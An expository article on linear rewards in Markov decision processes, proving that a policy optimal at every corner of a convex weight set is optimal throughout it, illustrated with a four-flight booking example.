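# When one policy is optimal for every reward weighting in a convex set

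## Rewards as weighted features, and what a policy collects

In reinforcement learning and in planning under uncertainty, a reward function scores what an agent does, and the agent's task is to maximize the total score over time. Designers often build the score as a weighted sum of measurable features of the outcome, such as price, travel time or fuel burnt. Each feature's weight sets how much one unit of it counts. Designers can usually name the features easily but have trouble choosing the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver constantly trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, but they doubted that they could write down this trade-off as numbers.

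A designer who cannot fix the weights may still be able to confine them to a set. Often the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If a single policy (a rule for acting) is optimal for every weighting in the set, the agent can follow it without learning the true weights. Otherwise, the agent has to keep several policies ready, find out more about the weights, or compromise. A policy that is optimal at every corner of the set is optimal throughout it, so it is enough to check the corners. This works because a policy's score under any weighting depends only on the weights and a list of numbers that summarises what the policy does.

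### The decision problem

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A start distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. S and A are finite in what follows.

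In a finite-horizon problem, the process stops after a fixed number of steps, and the agent's total is the sum of its rewards. In a discounted problem, the process runs forever, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ before being added to the total, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35.

A policy π gives a probability for each action in each state. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state. With a finite horizon, the probabilities may also depend on the step. A policy's expected return is the expected total of its rewards, discounted if the problem uses a discount factor. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

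A linear reward adds one piece of structure. Let φ(s, a) be a vector of k numbers, the features of taking action a in state s, and let w be a vector of k weights. Then

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a).

Abbeel and Ng attached features to states alone, and noted that features of state-action pairs cause no extra difficulty.

### Feature expectations

The expected return of a policy under a linear reward splits into a part that depends on the weights and a part that depends on the behaviour. In the discounted case the derivation, which Abbeel and Ng give in three lines, runs:

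expected return of π = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]
= E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ)]
= w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)].

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third takes w outside the sum and the expectation, which is legitimate because w is the same at every step and both operations are linear. What remains inside is a vector of k numbers that does not involve w at all. Abbeel and Ng named it the feature expectations of the policy:

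μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)], so that the expected return is w·μ(π).

Each coordinate is the expected total of one feature. If a vehicle burns one litre of fuel at every step forever and γ = 0.9, its fuel coordinate is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. For a finite horizon, the same derivation holds without discounting and with the sum ending at the last step.

Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn the same return under every w, even if they behave differently. For example, a traveller who cares only about toll and driving time has no reason to prefer one of two roads home if both have the same toll and driving time, however much weight the traveller gives to each. Conversely, two policies that earn the same return under every w have equal feature expectations. Their returns are equal under the weight vector with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, so the first coordinates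 of their feature expectations agree, and the same argument applies to every other coordinate.

Policies with nearly equal feature expectations also have nearly equal returns. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their returns differ by at most the length of w times the distance between their feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng used this bound to imitate an expert. If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its return is also within ε of the expert's for any weights of length at most 1, even if the learner never identifies the expert's actual weights.

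Work on multi-objective decision problems uses the same quantity under another name. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014), the reward is a vector with one entry per objective, so a policy's value is also a vector. A linear "scalarisation" takes the inner product of that value with w. The survey's objectives are the features, and its vector value is μ(π).

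### Mixtures, hulls and corners

A convex combination of vectors x₁, …, xₙ is a weighted average λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ in which the λs are non-negative and sum to 1. The convex combinations of two vectors fill the straight segment between them. The convex hull of a collection of vectors is the set of all their convex combinations. For points in the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, and its vertices are the points that are not convex combinations of two other points in the polytope. When the polytope is a set of weight vectors, its vertices are the corners of the weight set. In the multi-objective literature, "convex hull" can also mean the set of policies, or of their value vectors, that are optimal for at least one weighting, as Roijers and colleagues note in a footnote.

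Policies can be mixed too. Suppose an agent chooses a policy at random before the first step, following π₁ throughout with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. The feature expectations of this mixture are the weighted average λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂). So if two vectors of feature expectations are achievable, every point on the segment between them is achievable, and the achievable set is convex. Choosing again at every step would generally give different feature expectations, because the agent could reach states that neither policy visits on its own.

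### Why the achievable totals form a polytope

Convexity alone would allow a disc or an egg. To see that the set has flat sides and finitely many vertices, it helps to count visits before counting features. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the occupancy measure of a policy as its expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

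η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Every visit to (s, a) contributes the features φ(s, a), so μ(π) is the sum of η(s, a)φ(s, a) over all state-action pairs. The feature expectations μ(π) are therefore linear in the occupancy measure η.

Any table of rewards, with one number for each state-action pair, can be written as a linear reward. Each pair gets its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, and w lists the table entries. Then w·φ(s, a) is the entry for (s, a), and a policy's feature expectations are its occupancy measure. This requires one weight per pair, so 100 states and 4 actions need 400 weights. Linearity restricts the reward only when the designer uses fewer features than there are pairs.

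Occupancy measures obey a conservation law. Write ρ(s′) for the probability of starting in s′. For every state s′,

Σₐ η(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) η(s, a).

The left side counts discounted visits to s′, and the right side counts starts in s′ plus discounted arrivals. Summing the equations over all states gives N = 1 + γN, where N is the total number of discounted visits. So N = 1/(1 − γ), and since η ≥ 0, no entry can exceed this total. The solutions η therefore form a polytope, because they are bounded and defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities.

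Every point of that polytope comes from a policy. Given η, the policy takes action a in state s with probability η(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. If s has no visits, the ratio is undefined and the policy can take any action there. Mifrani and Noll (2025) prove this correspondence for a finite horizon in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* by building the policy one step at a time. Treating an MDP as a linear program over visit frequencies is a much older idea, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) credits to Manne in 1960.

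The vertices of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) has a short proof in two halves:

- Suppose a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were a mixture of two others. Wherever it has a zero, both of the others must have a zero, since neither can be negative. Both underlying policies therefore take the same actions as the deterministic one in every state they reach, and all three measures coincide. So the point is a vertex.
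- For any vertex there is some reward that the vertex alone maximises. Every reward in an MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so that policy must sit at the vertex.

The linear map from visits to features sends this polytope to the set of achievable feature expectations, which is also a polytope, usually of far lower dimension. A deterministic policy also achieves each vertex of this feature polytope. For each vertex, there is a weight vector w that the vertex alone maximises. The MDP with reward w·φ has a deterministic optimal policy, so that policy's feature expectations must equal the vertex.

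The converse is false. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) points out that a deterministic policy may give a point in the interior of the achievable set. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives an example in which deterministic policies can far outnumber vertices of that set. The example has one feature and two steps. The first step leads at random to one of m states, with probabilities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on, and in each state the agent picks a feature value of 0 or 1. With m = 3, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the eight deterministic policies give eight different expected totals, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The achievable set is the interval from 0 to 1, which has two vertices. With m = 10, there are 1,024 distinct totals and still two vertices.

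The polytope result does not depend on discounting. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves it for a finite horizon, using the same occupancy-measure approach. Luo and Pappas prove it for long-run average cost, provided that under every stationary policy the process settles into a single recurring group of states. For the discounted case, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) state it in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* with the extra assumption that every state has a positive probability of being the initial state. The conservation argument above does not need that assumption.

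### Where a convex set of weights comes from

The other convex set in the problem is the weight set W. The most direct way it can arise is from a handful of candidate rewards. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider an agent with two sources of evidence about what a person wants, such as her words and her past choices. The sources point to different weight vectors, so at least one is wrong. One response they examine is to treat every convex combination of the two vectors as possible, which makes W a line segment with the two vectors as its corners.

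If errors can affect each weight separately, the segment is too small. A designer may instead allow each weight its own interval, which makes W a box. Krasheninnikov and colleagues observe that the vector (0, 0, 1) takes each entry from one of the candidates (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) but is not a mixture of the two. The box contains this vector. It has four corners, compared with the segment's two, and a box has 2ᵈ corners when d of the weights are uncertain.

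Sometimes the designer knows only the objectives' order of importance. With three objectives, the weights that satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0 and sum to 1 form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Without the ranking, the non-negative weights that sum to 1 form a larger triangle, whose corners each put all the weight on one objective. The larger set suits an example from Roijers and colleagues, in which a transport planner must weigh delay against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily.

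Comparisons between policies also produce convex sets of weights. Policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ exactly when w·(μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)) ≥ 0, a linear inequality that restricts w to a half-space. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm adds one such inequality for each earlier policy that the expert should beat. The intersection of any number of half-spaces is convex. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the order of the policies, so we can also fix the scale of the weights to keep the set bounded.

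### Four flights

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate conflicting evidence with a software assistant that must book a flight for its owner, Alice. The four available flights differ in price and duration. Alice has said she wants the shortest one, which suggests weights of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour. In the past she has tended to book cheap flights, which suggests −9 on each dollar and −1 on each hour. The weights are negative because Alice prefers less of both features.

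This example is an MDP with one state, one step and four actions. The feature expectations of "book flight A" are A's price and hours, (1, 9). Randomised policies give the rest of the polytope, which here is a quadrilateral with the four flights as its vertices. For example, choosing between A and D with a fair coin gives an expected price of $5 and an expected duration of 5 hours. Flight B also takes 5 hours but costs $2.

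If we divide both weight vectors by 10 and reverse their signs, the problem becomes minimising a cost with weight p on price and 1 − p on hours. Alice's words correspond to p = 0.1 and her past bookings to p = 0.9. The weight set is the interval between these two values, which are its corners. Flight A costs p·1 + (1 − p)·9 = 9 − 8p, and we calculate the other flights' costs in the same way.

| Flight | Price | Hours | Cost to minimise |
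|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 9 | 9 − 8p |
| B | $2 | 5 | 5 − 3p |
| C | $6 | 2 | 2 + 4p |
| D | $9 | 1 | 1 + 8p |

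## Why a policy optimal at every corner is optimal throughout

Suppose Alice's weight on price is between 0.45 and 0.75. Flight B has the lowest cost of the four flights at both ends of this range, with a cost of 3.65 at p = 0.45 and 2.75 at p = 0.75. B must then have the lowest cost at every weight in between too, so there is no need to check those infinitely many weights. The table below gives the flights' costs at the ends and midpoint of this range and of the wider range from 0.1 to 0.9.

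| Weight on price, p | A | B | C | D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | D |
| 0.45 | 5.4 | 3.65 | 3.8 | 4.6 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 | B |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.75 | 5 | 7 | B |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.2 | A |

### The corner theorem

Let the weight set W be the convex hull of the weight vectors c₁, …, cₘ, called its corners. The theorem is that a policy π is optimal for every weight vector in W if and only if it is optimal at every corner.

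One direction is immediate, because the corners belong to W. For the other, suppose π is optimal at every corner and take any w in W. By the definition of a convex hull, w = λ₁c₁ + … + λₘcₘ, where the λs are non-negative and sum to 1. Then for any other policy π′,

w·μ(π′) = λ₁ c₁·μ(π′) + … + λₘ cₘ·μ(π′)
≤ λ₁ c₁·μ(π) + … + λₘ cₘ·μ(π)
= w·μ(π).

π earns at least as much as π′ at each corner, so the inequality holds term by term. Therefore no policy earns more than π at w.

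In the flight example, B's lead over A is 1.75 at p = 0.45 and 0.25 at p = 0.75. At the midpoint, p = 0.6, the lead is 1, the mean of the two. Because the lead is linear in p and positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them.

The same result exists in linear programming, where the task is to maximise a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. Gao and Inuiguchi, in *Robust Optimality Analysis for Linear Programming Problems with Uncertain Objective Function Coefficients*, call a solution "necessarily optimal" if it is optimal for every vector of weights in a given range. They prove that when the range is a polytope, a solution is necessarily optimal exactly when it is optimal at every vertex of the range. Their proof covers only non-degenerate solutions, which are vertices of the feasible region where only as many constraints meet as are needed to determine the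 point, whereas the inequality above holds without this condition.

Gao and Inuiguchi also claim, incorrectly, that a possibly optimal solution must be optimal at some vertex of the range. On the range from 0.1 to 0.9, D costs least at one end and A at the other, but B costs least at p = 0.5. They wrongly assume in their proof that a solution optimal at no vertex cannot be optimal at a mixture of vertices. Checking the corners can therefore prove that a policy is optimal everywhere in the set, but not that it is optimal nowhere in the set.

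The corner theorem also explains a rule from sensitivity analysis, the study of how far a problem's numbers can change before its solution does. Each weight has an allowance, which is how far it can move on its own while the current solution stays optimal. Under the "100 Percent Rule", which Gao and Inuiguchi credit to Bradley, Hax and Magnanti, several weights can move together if the fractions of their allowances that they use add up to at most 1. For example, B is the best flight when the weights are 0.6 on each dollar and 0.4 on each hour. It stays best if the price weight alone rises as far as 1.6, or if the hours weight alone rises as far as 0.8. Raising the price weight to 1.1 and the hours weight to 0.6 uses half of each allowance, and B is still best, with a weighted total of 5.2 against 6.5 for the next best flight, A. The rule works because (1.1, 0.6) is the midpoint of (1.6, 0.4)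 and (0.6, 0.8), and B is optimal at both. If the fractions add up to less than 1, the new weights are a mixture of points like these and the original weights, where B is also optimal.

### What the proof relies on

The calculation writes a policy's return at w as a weighted average of its returns at the corners, which works because the return w·μ(π) is linear in w. If the return were not linear, a policy could be optimal at every corner but not in between. For example, suppose option X always scores 0 and option Y scores p(1 − p) − 0.1, where p is the weight. X is better at p = 0 and p = 1, where Y scores −0.1, but Y is better at p = 0.5, where it scores 0.15.

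The coefficients λ must also be non-negative. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the term-by-term comparison fails for weights outside the hull. For example, p = 0.9 equals −0.5 × 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.75. B leads A by 1.75 at p = 0.45 and by 0.25 at p = 0.75, but its lead at p = 0.9 is −0.5 × 1.75 + 1.5 × 0.25 = −0.5, so A is better there by 0.5.

Finally, the same policies must be available at every corner and at every mixture. If an airline showed an extra flight only to customers who care roughly equally about price and time, B could be the best flight at both ends of the range but worse than the extra flight in the middle. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states a version of this condition for an agent that acts on behalf of several people (the principals). The principals may disagree about how the environment works as well as about what they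 want, so each has a separate decision problem in mind. Two such problems are "compatible" if any policy for one can serve as a policy for the other, which requires the same actions, the same possible observations and the same number of steps.

Two compatible problems can have different probabilities. Critch and Russell mix the problems by flipping a weighted coin at the start to decide which one the agent is in. A policy's expected payoff in the mixture is the weighted average of its expected payoffs in the two problems. The corner argument therefore still applies, and a policy that is optimal in both problems is optimal in every mixture of them.

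### When every corner leads to the same behaviour

Krasheninnikov and colleagues came to the theorem by asking what an agent should believe when two sources give it different rewards. If optimising either reward leads to the same behaviour, they want the agent's combined beliefs to favour that behaviour too. The agent can then act without having to keep other options open.

They prove in Theorem 3 that if optimising c₁ and optimising c₂ give the same feature expectations, F, then optimising any mixture bc₁ + (1 − b)c₂, with b between 0 and 1, also gives F. Their Theorem 4 covers the larger set that arises when errors can affect each weight separately. If optimising each vector that takes each of its weights from one source or the other gives F, then optimising any mixture of those vectors does too.

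Flight B satisfies both conditions when the sources put weights of (0.45, 0.55) and (0.75, 0.25) on price and hours. Taking one weight from each source gives two more vectors, (0.45, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.55). B's weighted total is 2.15 with the first of these and 4.25 with the second, lower than any other flight's in each case.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other achievable feature expectations F′ earned more than F at a mixture:

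b c₁·F′ + (1 − b) c₂·F′ > b c₁·F + (1 − b) c₂·F.

The left side can be larger only if at least one of its terms is larger than the matching term on the right. So F′ must earn more than F under c₁ or c₂. But F is optimal under both, which is a contradiction. The second theorem has the same proof with more terms.

The appendix of Krasheninnikov and colleagues gives the mixture as bc₁ − (1 − b)c₂. The minus sign is a misprint for a plus, and the claim would be false with a minus. In the flight example, the two weight vectors, written as rewards, are (−0.45, −0.55) and (−0.75, −0.25). With b = ½, the misprinted formula gives (0.15, −0.15), which rewards paying more and travelling less. D would be best under that reward, although B is best under both of the original ones.

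When the optimal policies for two rewards agree on only one feature, the optimal policy for a mixture of those rewards may differ on it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a household robot not to ask whether to use soap when both candidate rewards lead it to use soap. The theorems guarantee this only if the two rewards also lead to the same totals for every other feature. The researchers' counterexample has three options and the weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Suppose, for instance, that the options' features are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8, 0). The first weight vector selects the first option and the second selects the second, and both options have a third feature of 1. The equal mixture (½, ½, 0) gives the first two options 0.5 each and the third option 0.8, so it selects the third option, whose third feature is 0.

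### Ties

The contradiction shows that F is optimal at every mixture. Krasheninnikov and colleagues claim slightly more in their theorems, that optimising a mixture returns F itself. This can fail if policies tie. Suppose flight B has aisle and window seats, and neither source gives the seat any weight. An agent might book the aisle at both corners and the window at a mixture. The two choices have different feature expectations but the same return. The stronger claim holds if there are no ties, or if the agent always breaks them the same way, such as by taking whichever tied policy comes first in a fixed list.

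Ties also mean that equal feature expectations at the corners are sufficient but not necessary for a common optimal policy to exist. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that a problem with a single reward has one optimal value but may have many optimal policies. At p = 3/7, flights B and C tie at a cost of about 3.71, and at p = 0.8, B and A tie at 2.6. A solver that returns one optimal flight at each end of this range might return C and A, which have very different prices and durations. B is optimal at both ends and therefore throughout, but comparing only the two returned flights would not reveal this.

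Solving the problem at a point inside the range avoids this difficulty. A mixture of the corners is strictly positive if every λ is greater than zero. If a common optimal policy exists, the policies optimal at any strictly positive mixture are exactly those optimal at every corner.

To see why, let π be a common optimal policy, and let π′ be any policy that is optimal at the mixture. They earn the same return there, so

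λ₁[c₁·μ(π) − c₁·μ(π′)] + … + λₘ[cₘ·μ(π) − cₘ·μ(π′)] = 0.

Every λ is positive, and no bracket is negative because π is optimal at every corner. Each bracket must therefore be zero, so π′ is also optimal at every corner. The converse follows from the corner theorem.

On the range from 3/7 to 0.8, the optimal flights are B and C at one end and A and B at the other. Only B is optimal at both ends, so it is the only optimal flight at any point strictly between the ends. Likewise, if one corner has a unique optimal policy and some policy is optimal at every corner, they are the same policy, and it is the unique optimum at every mixture that gives every corner positive weight. Policies with the same feature expectations count as one policy here.

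These conclusions depend on a common optimal policy existing. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from earlier work in which none does. It has one state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. With equal weights, the first two actions tie for best at 1.5 per step, so always taking the first action is optimal. That policy is also optimal when all the weight is on the first objective, but it earns nothing when all the weight is on the second. A policy that is optimal inside the set may therefore not be optimal throughout. To check whether it is, we need to know the most an agent could earn at each corner.

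### The optimal value is convex in the weights

Write V*(w) for the optimal value at w, the highest return that any policy earns under those weights:

V*(w) = max over π of w·μ(π).

Finding an optimal policy thus means finding the point of the achievable set furthest in the direction of w. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) explains that the optimal feature expectations lie on the boundary of this set, and that w is perpendicular to the boundary there. On a smooth boundary, such as a circle, each point has only one perpendicular direction, so weight vectors that point in different directions have different optima. At a vertex of a polytope, a range of directions counts as perpendicular, so one policy can be optimal for many weightings.

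The shape of V* also follows from the polytope. Deterministic policies achieve all of the polytope's vertices, and a mixture of vertices never has a higher value than the best of them. V*(w) is therefore the maximum of w·μ(π) over the finitely many deterministic policies. Each w·μ(π) is linear in w, so V* is convex and piecewise linear, with a kink wherever the best policy changes. Roijers and colleagues draw it for two objectives as the upper surface of a set of straight lines, one per policy. They note that the same shape is well known from decision problems in which the agent cannot observe the state directly.

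A function is convex if its value at a mixture is never more than the mixture of its values. For two weight vectors w and w′ and a λ between 0 and 1,

V*(λw + (1 − λ)w′) = max over π of [λ w·μ(π) + (1 − λ) w′·μ(π)]
≤ λV*(w) + (1 − λ)V*(w′).

The total on the second line is at least as high as on the first, because each weight vector has its own best policy instead of both sharing one.

Park and colleagues prove both properties differently, using value iteration, which starts with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly replaces it with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They show by induction that after any number of rounds, the estimate at a mixture of two weight vectors is at most the same mixture of the estimates at those two vectors. Taking the limit over rounds shows that the optimal value is convex. For piecewise linearity, they divide the space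 of weights according to which action is best in each state. Inside each piece one deterministic policy is optimal, so the value is linear there. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are at most |A| raised to the power |S| pieces. The flight problem has one state and four actions, so it can have at most four pieces, and it has exactly four.

Their argument applies to the value of each state as well as to the average over starting states. They also show that the value stays convex if the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly.

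### A test at a single weighting

Choose any strictly positive mixture w = λ₁c₁ + … + λₘcₘ. Convexity gives

V*(w) ≤ λ₁V*(c₁) + … + λₘV*(cₘ).

A common optimal policy exists if and only if the two sides are equal. If there is one, it earns V*(cᵢ) at each corner cᵢ, so at w it earns the whole of the right side. V*(w) cannot be lower than that, so the two sides are equal. For the converse, suppose the sides are equal and let π be any policy that is optimal at w. Then

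λ₁[V*(c₁) − c₁·μ(π)] + … + λₘ[V*(cₘ) − cₘ·μ(π)] = 0.

Each bracket is π's regret at a corner, which is the best possible return there minus π's return. Regret is never negative and every λ is positive, so every regret is zero and π is optimal at every corner.

The test requires solving m + 1 ordinary decision problems, one at each of the m corners and one at the mixture. It compares optimal values, which do not depend on which of several tied policies the solver returns. If the two sides are equal, any optimal policy at the mixture is a common optimal policy.

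The flights have costs instead of returns, so the inequality is reversed, and the lowest cost at a mixture is at least the mixture of the lowest costs. For the range from 0.45 to 0.75, the lowest costs at the ends are 3.65 and 2.75, with a mean of 3.2. The lowest cost at the midpoint, p = 0.6, is also 3.2, so one flight is optimal throughout the range. Checking any other point strictly inside the range gives the same result. For example, p = 0.5 is five-sixths of 0.45 plus one-sixth of 0.75, and the same mixture of 3.65 and 2.75 is 3.5, which is B's cost at 0.5.

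The range from 0.1 to 0.9 fails the test. The lowest cost is 1.8 at each end, from D at p = 0.1 and from A at p = 0.9, so the mean is 1.8, but the lowest cost at p = 0.5 is 3.5. If the two ends were equally likely, Alice would save the difference of 1.7 on average by learning the right weights before booking.

The gap limits how badly the policy found at the mixture can do at each corner. If the gap is δ, the same calculation shows that this policy's regrets at the corners, weighted by the λs, add up to δ. Its regret at corner cᵢ is therefore at most δ/λᵢ. In the example, B's regrets are 2.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.9. Both weights are 0.5, so the gap is the mean of the regrets, 1.7, and the limit at each corner is 1.7/0.5 = 3.4. This limit is useful when a solver is only accurate to a few decimal places, because a tiny gap still shows that the policy is close to optimal at every corner,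 provided that no λ is very small.

### The ideal point

The test can also be stated geometrically by treating a policy's returns at the corners, c₁·μ(π), …, cₘ·μ(π), as the coordinates of a point. The ideal point, (V*(c₁), …, V*(cₘ)), has the best achievable return in every coordinate. Achieving different coordinates of the ideal point may require different policies. A common optimal policy is one that achieves all of them.

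For p from 0.45 to 0.75, the ideal costs are (3.65, 2.75), and B has these costs. For p from 0.1 to 0.9, the ideal costs are (1.8, 1.8), and no flight has them: A has costs of (8.2, 1.8), B has (4.7, 2.3), C has (2.4, 5.6) and D has (1.8, 8.2).

If no single flight is optimal at every corner, choosing at random between flights doesn't help. A randomised policy's regret at a corner is the average of the regrets of the policies it mixes, so it is zero only if each of them has zero regret there. Every randomised policy has the same feature expectations as some mixture of deterministic policies, so a common optimal policy exists only if a deterministic one does, and a search for one can ignore randomised policies.

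If some policy reaches the ideal point, we don't have to trade one corner off against another. Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. If we treat each corner as a principal, a policy that reaches the ideal point is at least as good for every principal as any other policy. A policy that misses the ideal point is worse than this one for at least one principal and better for none, so it is not Pareto-optimal.

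Critch and Russell also give an example in which no policy reaches the ideal point. A robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each would expect 30 from a robot that always gave them the whole cake, so the ideal point is (30, 30). Splitting the cake in half gives each of them 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and no policy achieves a higher average of the two expectations. Since 27 is less than 30, the average of their two best values, the one-point test shows that no policy is optimal for both Alice and Bob.

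In practice, a policy that is optimal for every weighting may be rare. Inuiguchi, Higashitani and Tanino (2000), in *Enumeration of Possibly Optimal Extreme Points in Linear Programming Problems*, consider uncertain weights in a polytope and remark that many problems have no solution that is optimal for all of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that two rewards from conflicting sources will rarely lead to the same totals for every feature. Whether a common optimum exists depends largely on how wide the weight set is. The flights have one for weights from 0.45 to 0.75, but not from 0.1 to 0.9.

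### Policies that are nearly optimal

An agent that learns by trial and error seldom finds an exactly optimal policy, but the corner theorem has an approximate version. If a policy's regret is at most ε at every corner, its regret is at most ε throughout the weight set.

The regret of π at w is

V*(w) − w·μ(π) = max over π′ of w·(μ(π′) − μ(π)).

With π fixed, each term in the maximum is linear in w, so regret is a convex function of w. The regret at w = λ₁c₁ + … + λₘcₘ is then at most the average of the regrets at the corners, weighted by the same λᵢ. If the regret at every corner is at most ε, the regret at w is also at most ε. Setting ε = 0 recovers the corner theorem.

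*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which is about inferring rewards from several imperfect demonstrators, uses the same formula with occupancy measures in place of feature expectations. The corner argument mixes rewards while holding the behaviour fixed, whereas the paper's proof mixes demonstrators while holding the reward fixed. It shows that if each demonstrator's regret has a known upper limit, the regret of a mixture of demonstrators is at most the average of those limits, weighted in the same way.

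Flight B is slightly worse than the best flight at both ends of the range from 0.4 to 0.85. At p = 0.4, B costs 3.8 and C costs 3.6, so B's regret is 0.2. At p = 0.85, B costs 2.45 and A costs 2.2, so B's regret is 0.25. A policy's largest regret over the weight set always occurs at a corner, though it may occur elsewhere too. Alice can therefore book B and be sure that her cost is within 0.25 of the best wherever her true weight lies in the range. Low regret inside a weight set does not guarantee low regret at its corners. For example, B has no regret at p = 0.5, but its regret at p = 0.1 is 2.9.

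### Changing the scale of a corner

Rewards from different sources may come in different units. Multiplying a corner by a positive number doesn't change the order of the policies there, so a common optimal policy exists after the rescaling if and only if one existed before.

Rescaling a corner does change the mixtures. Alice's two sources gave weights of (−1, −9) and (−9, −1) on price and hours, so their midpoint weighs them equally (p = 0.5). If the second source used units a hundred times smaller, its weights would be (−900, −100), and the midpoint would have p of about 0.89. But every mixture of the rescaled corners is a positive multiple of some mixture of the originals, so the hull covers the same trade-offs between price and time.

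Regret depends on the scale of the weights. At p = 0.9, where the weights sum to 1, B's weighted total of dollars and hours is 0.5 higher than A's. With the original weights of 9 on each dollar and 1 on each hour, it is 5 higher. A limit of ε on regret is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the weights at every corner is fixed.

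## The weights that one policy serves, and how to test a whole set

Flight B is the best of the four flights whenever the weight on price is between 3/7 and 0.8. Every policy has a set of weights for which it is optimal, although for some policies the set is almost empty. If we know a policy's set, we can tell whether the policy is optimal throughout W by checking whether W lies inside it.

### The optimality region

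The optimality region of a policy π contains every weight vector w that satisfies

w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≥ 0 for every policy π′.

Each inequality restricts w to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, so the region is convex. It is also a cone, because if w satisfies the inequalities, so does every positive multiple of w. By definition, a common optimal policy exists exactly when one policy's optimality region contains the weight set. The corner theorem follows because a convex region that contains the corners also contains their hull.

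It is enough to compare π with the policies at the vertices of the polytope of achievable feature expectations. For flight B this leaves three comparisons. Let u be the cost weight on each dollar and v the cost weight on each hour:

B costs no more than A when 2u + 5v ≤ u + 9v, which simplifies to u ≤ 4v. It costs no more than C when 2u + 5v ≤ 6u + 2v, that is, 3v ≤ 4u, and no more than D when 2u + 5v ≤ 9u + v, that is, 4v ≤ 7u.

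The first two imply the third, so B is the best flight for a traveller who would pay between 25 cents and about $1.33 to save an hour. Setting u = p and v = 1 − p again gives a range for p from 3/7 to 0.8.

In convex geometry, this region is called the normal cone of the polytope at μ(π). At a vertex, the directions perpendicular to the adjoining sides generate the cone. The side from A to B has direction (1, −4), which is perpendicular to (4, 1), and the side from B to C has direction (4, −3), which is perpendicular to (3, 4). So B is best for exactly the cost weights that are sums of non-negative multiples of (4, 1) and (3, 4).

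Policies between the vertices are optimal for smaller sets of weights. Choosing between B and C with a fair coin is optimal only for cost weights along the ray through (3, 4), where the two flights tie for best. Choosing between A and D with a fair coin is optimal only along the ray through (−1, −1), where the traveller enjoys spending money and sitting on aircraft equally. A policy whose feature expectations lie inside the quadrilateral is optimal only when both weights are zero.

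If two policies are both optimal for every weight vector in W, they have the same return for each one, so the difference between their feature expectations is perpendicular to every vector in W. If W contains k linearly independent vectors, where k is the number of features, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so all policies that are optimal throughout W have the same feature expectations.

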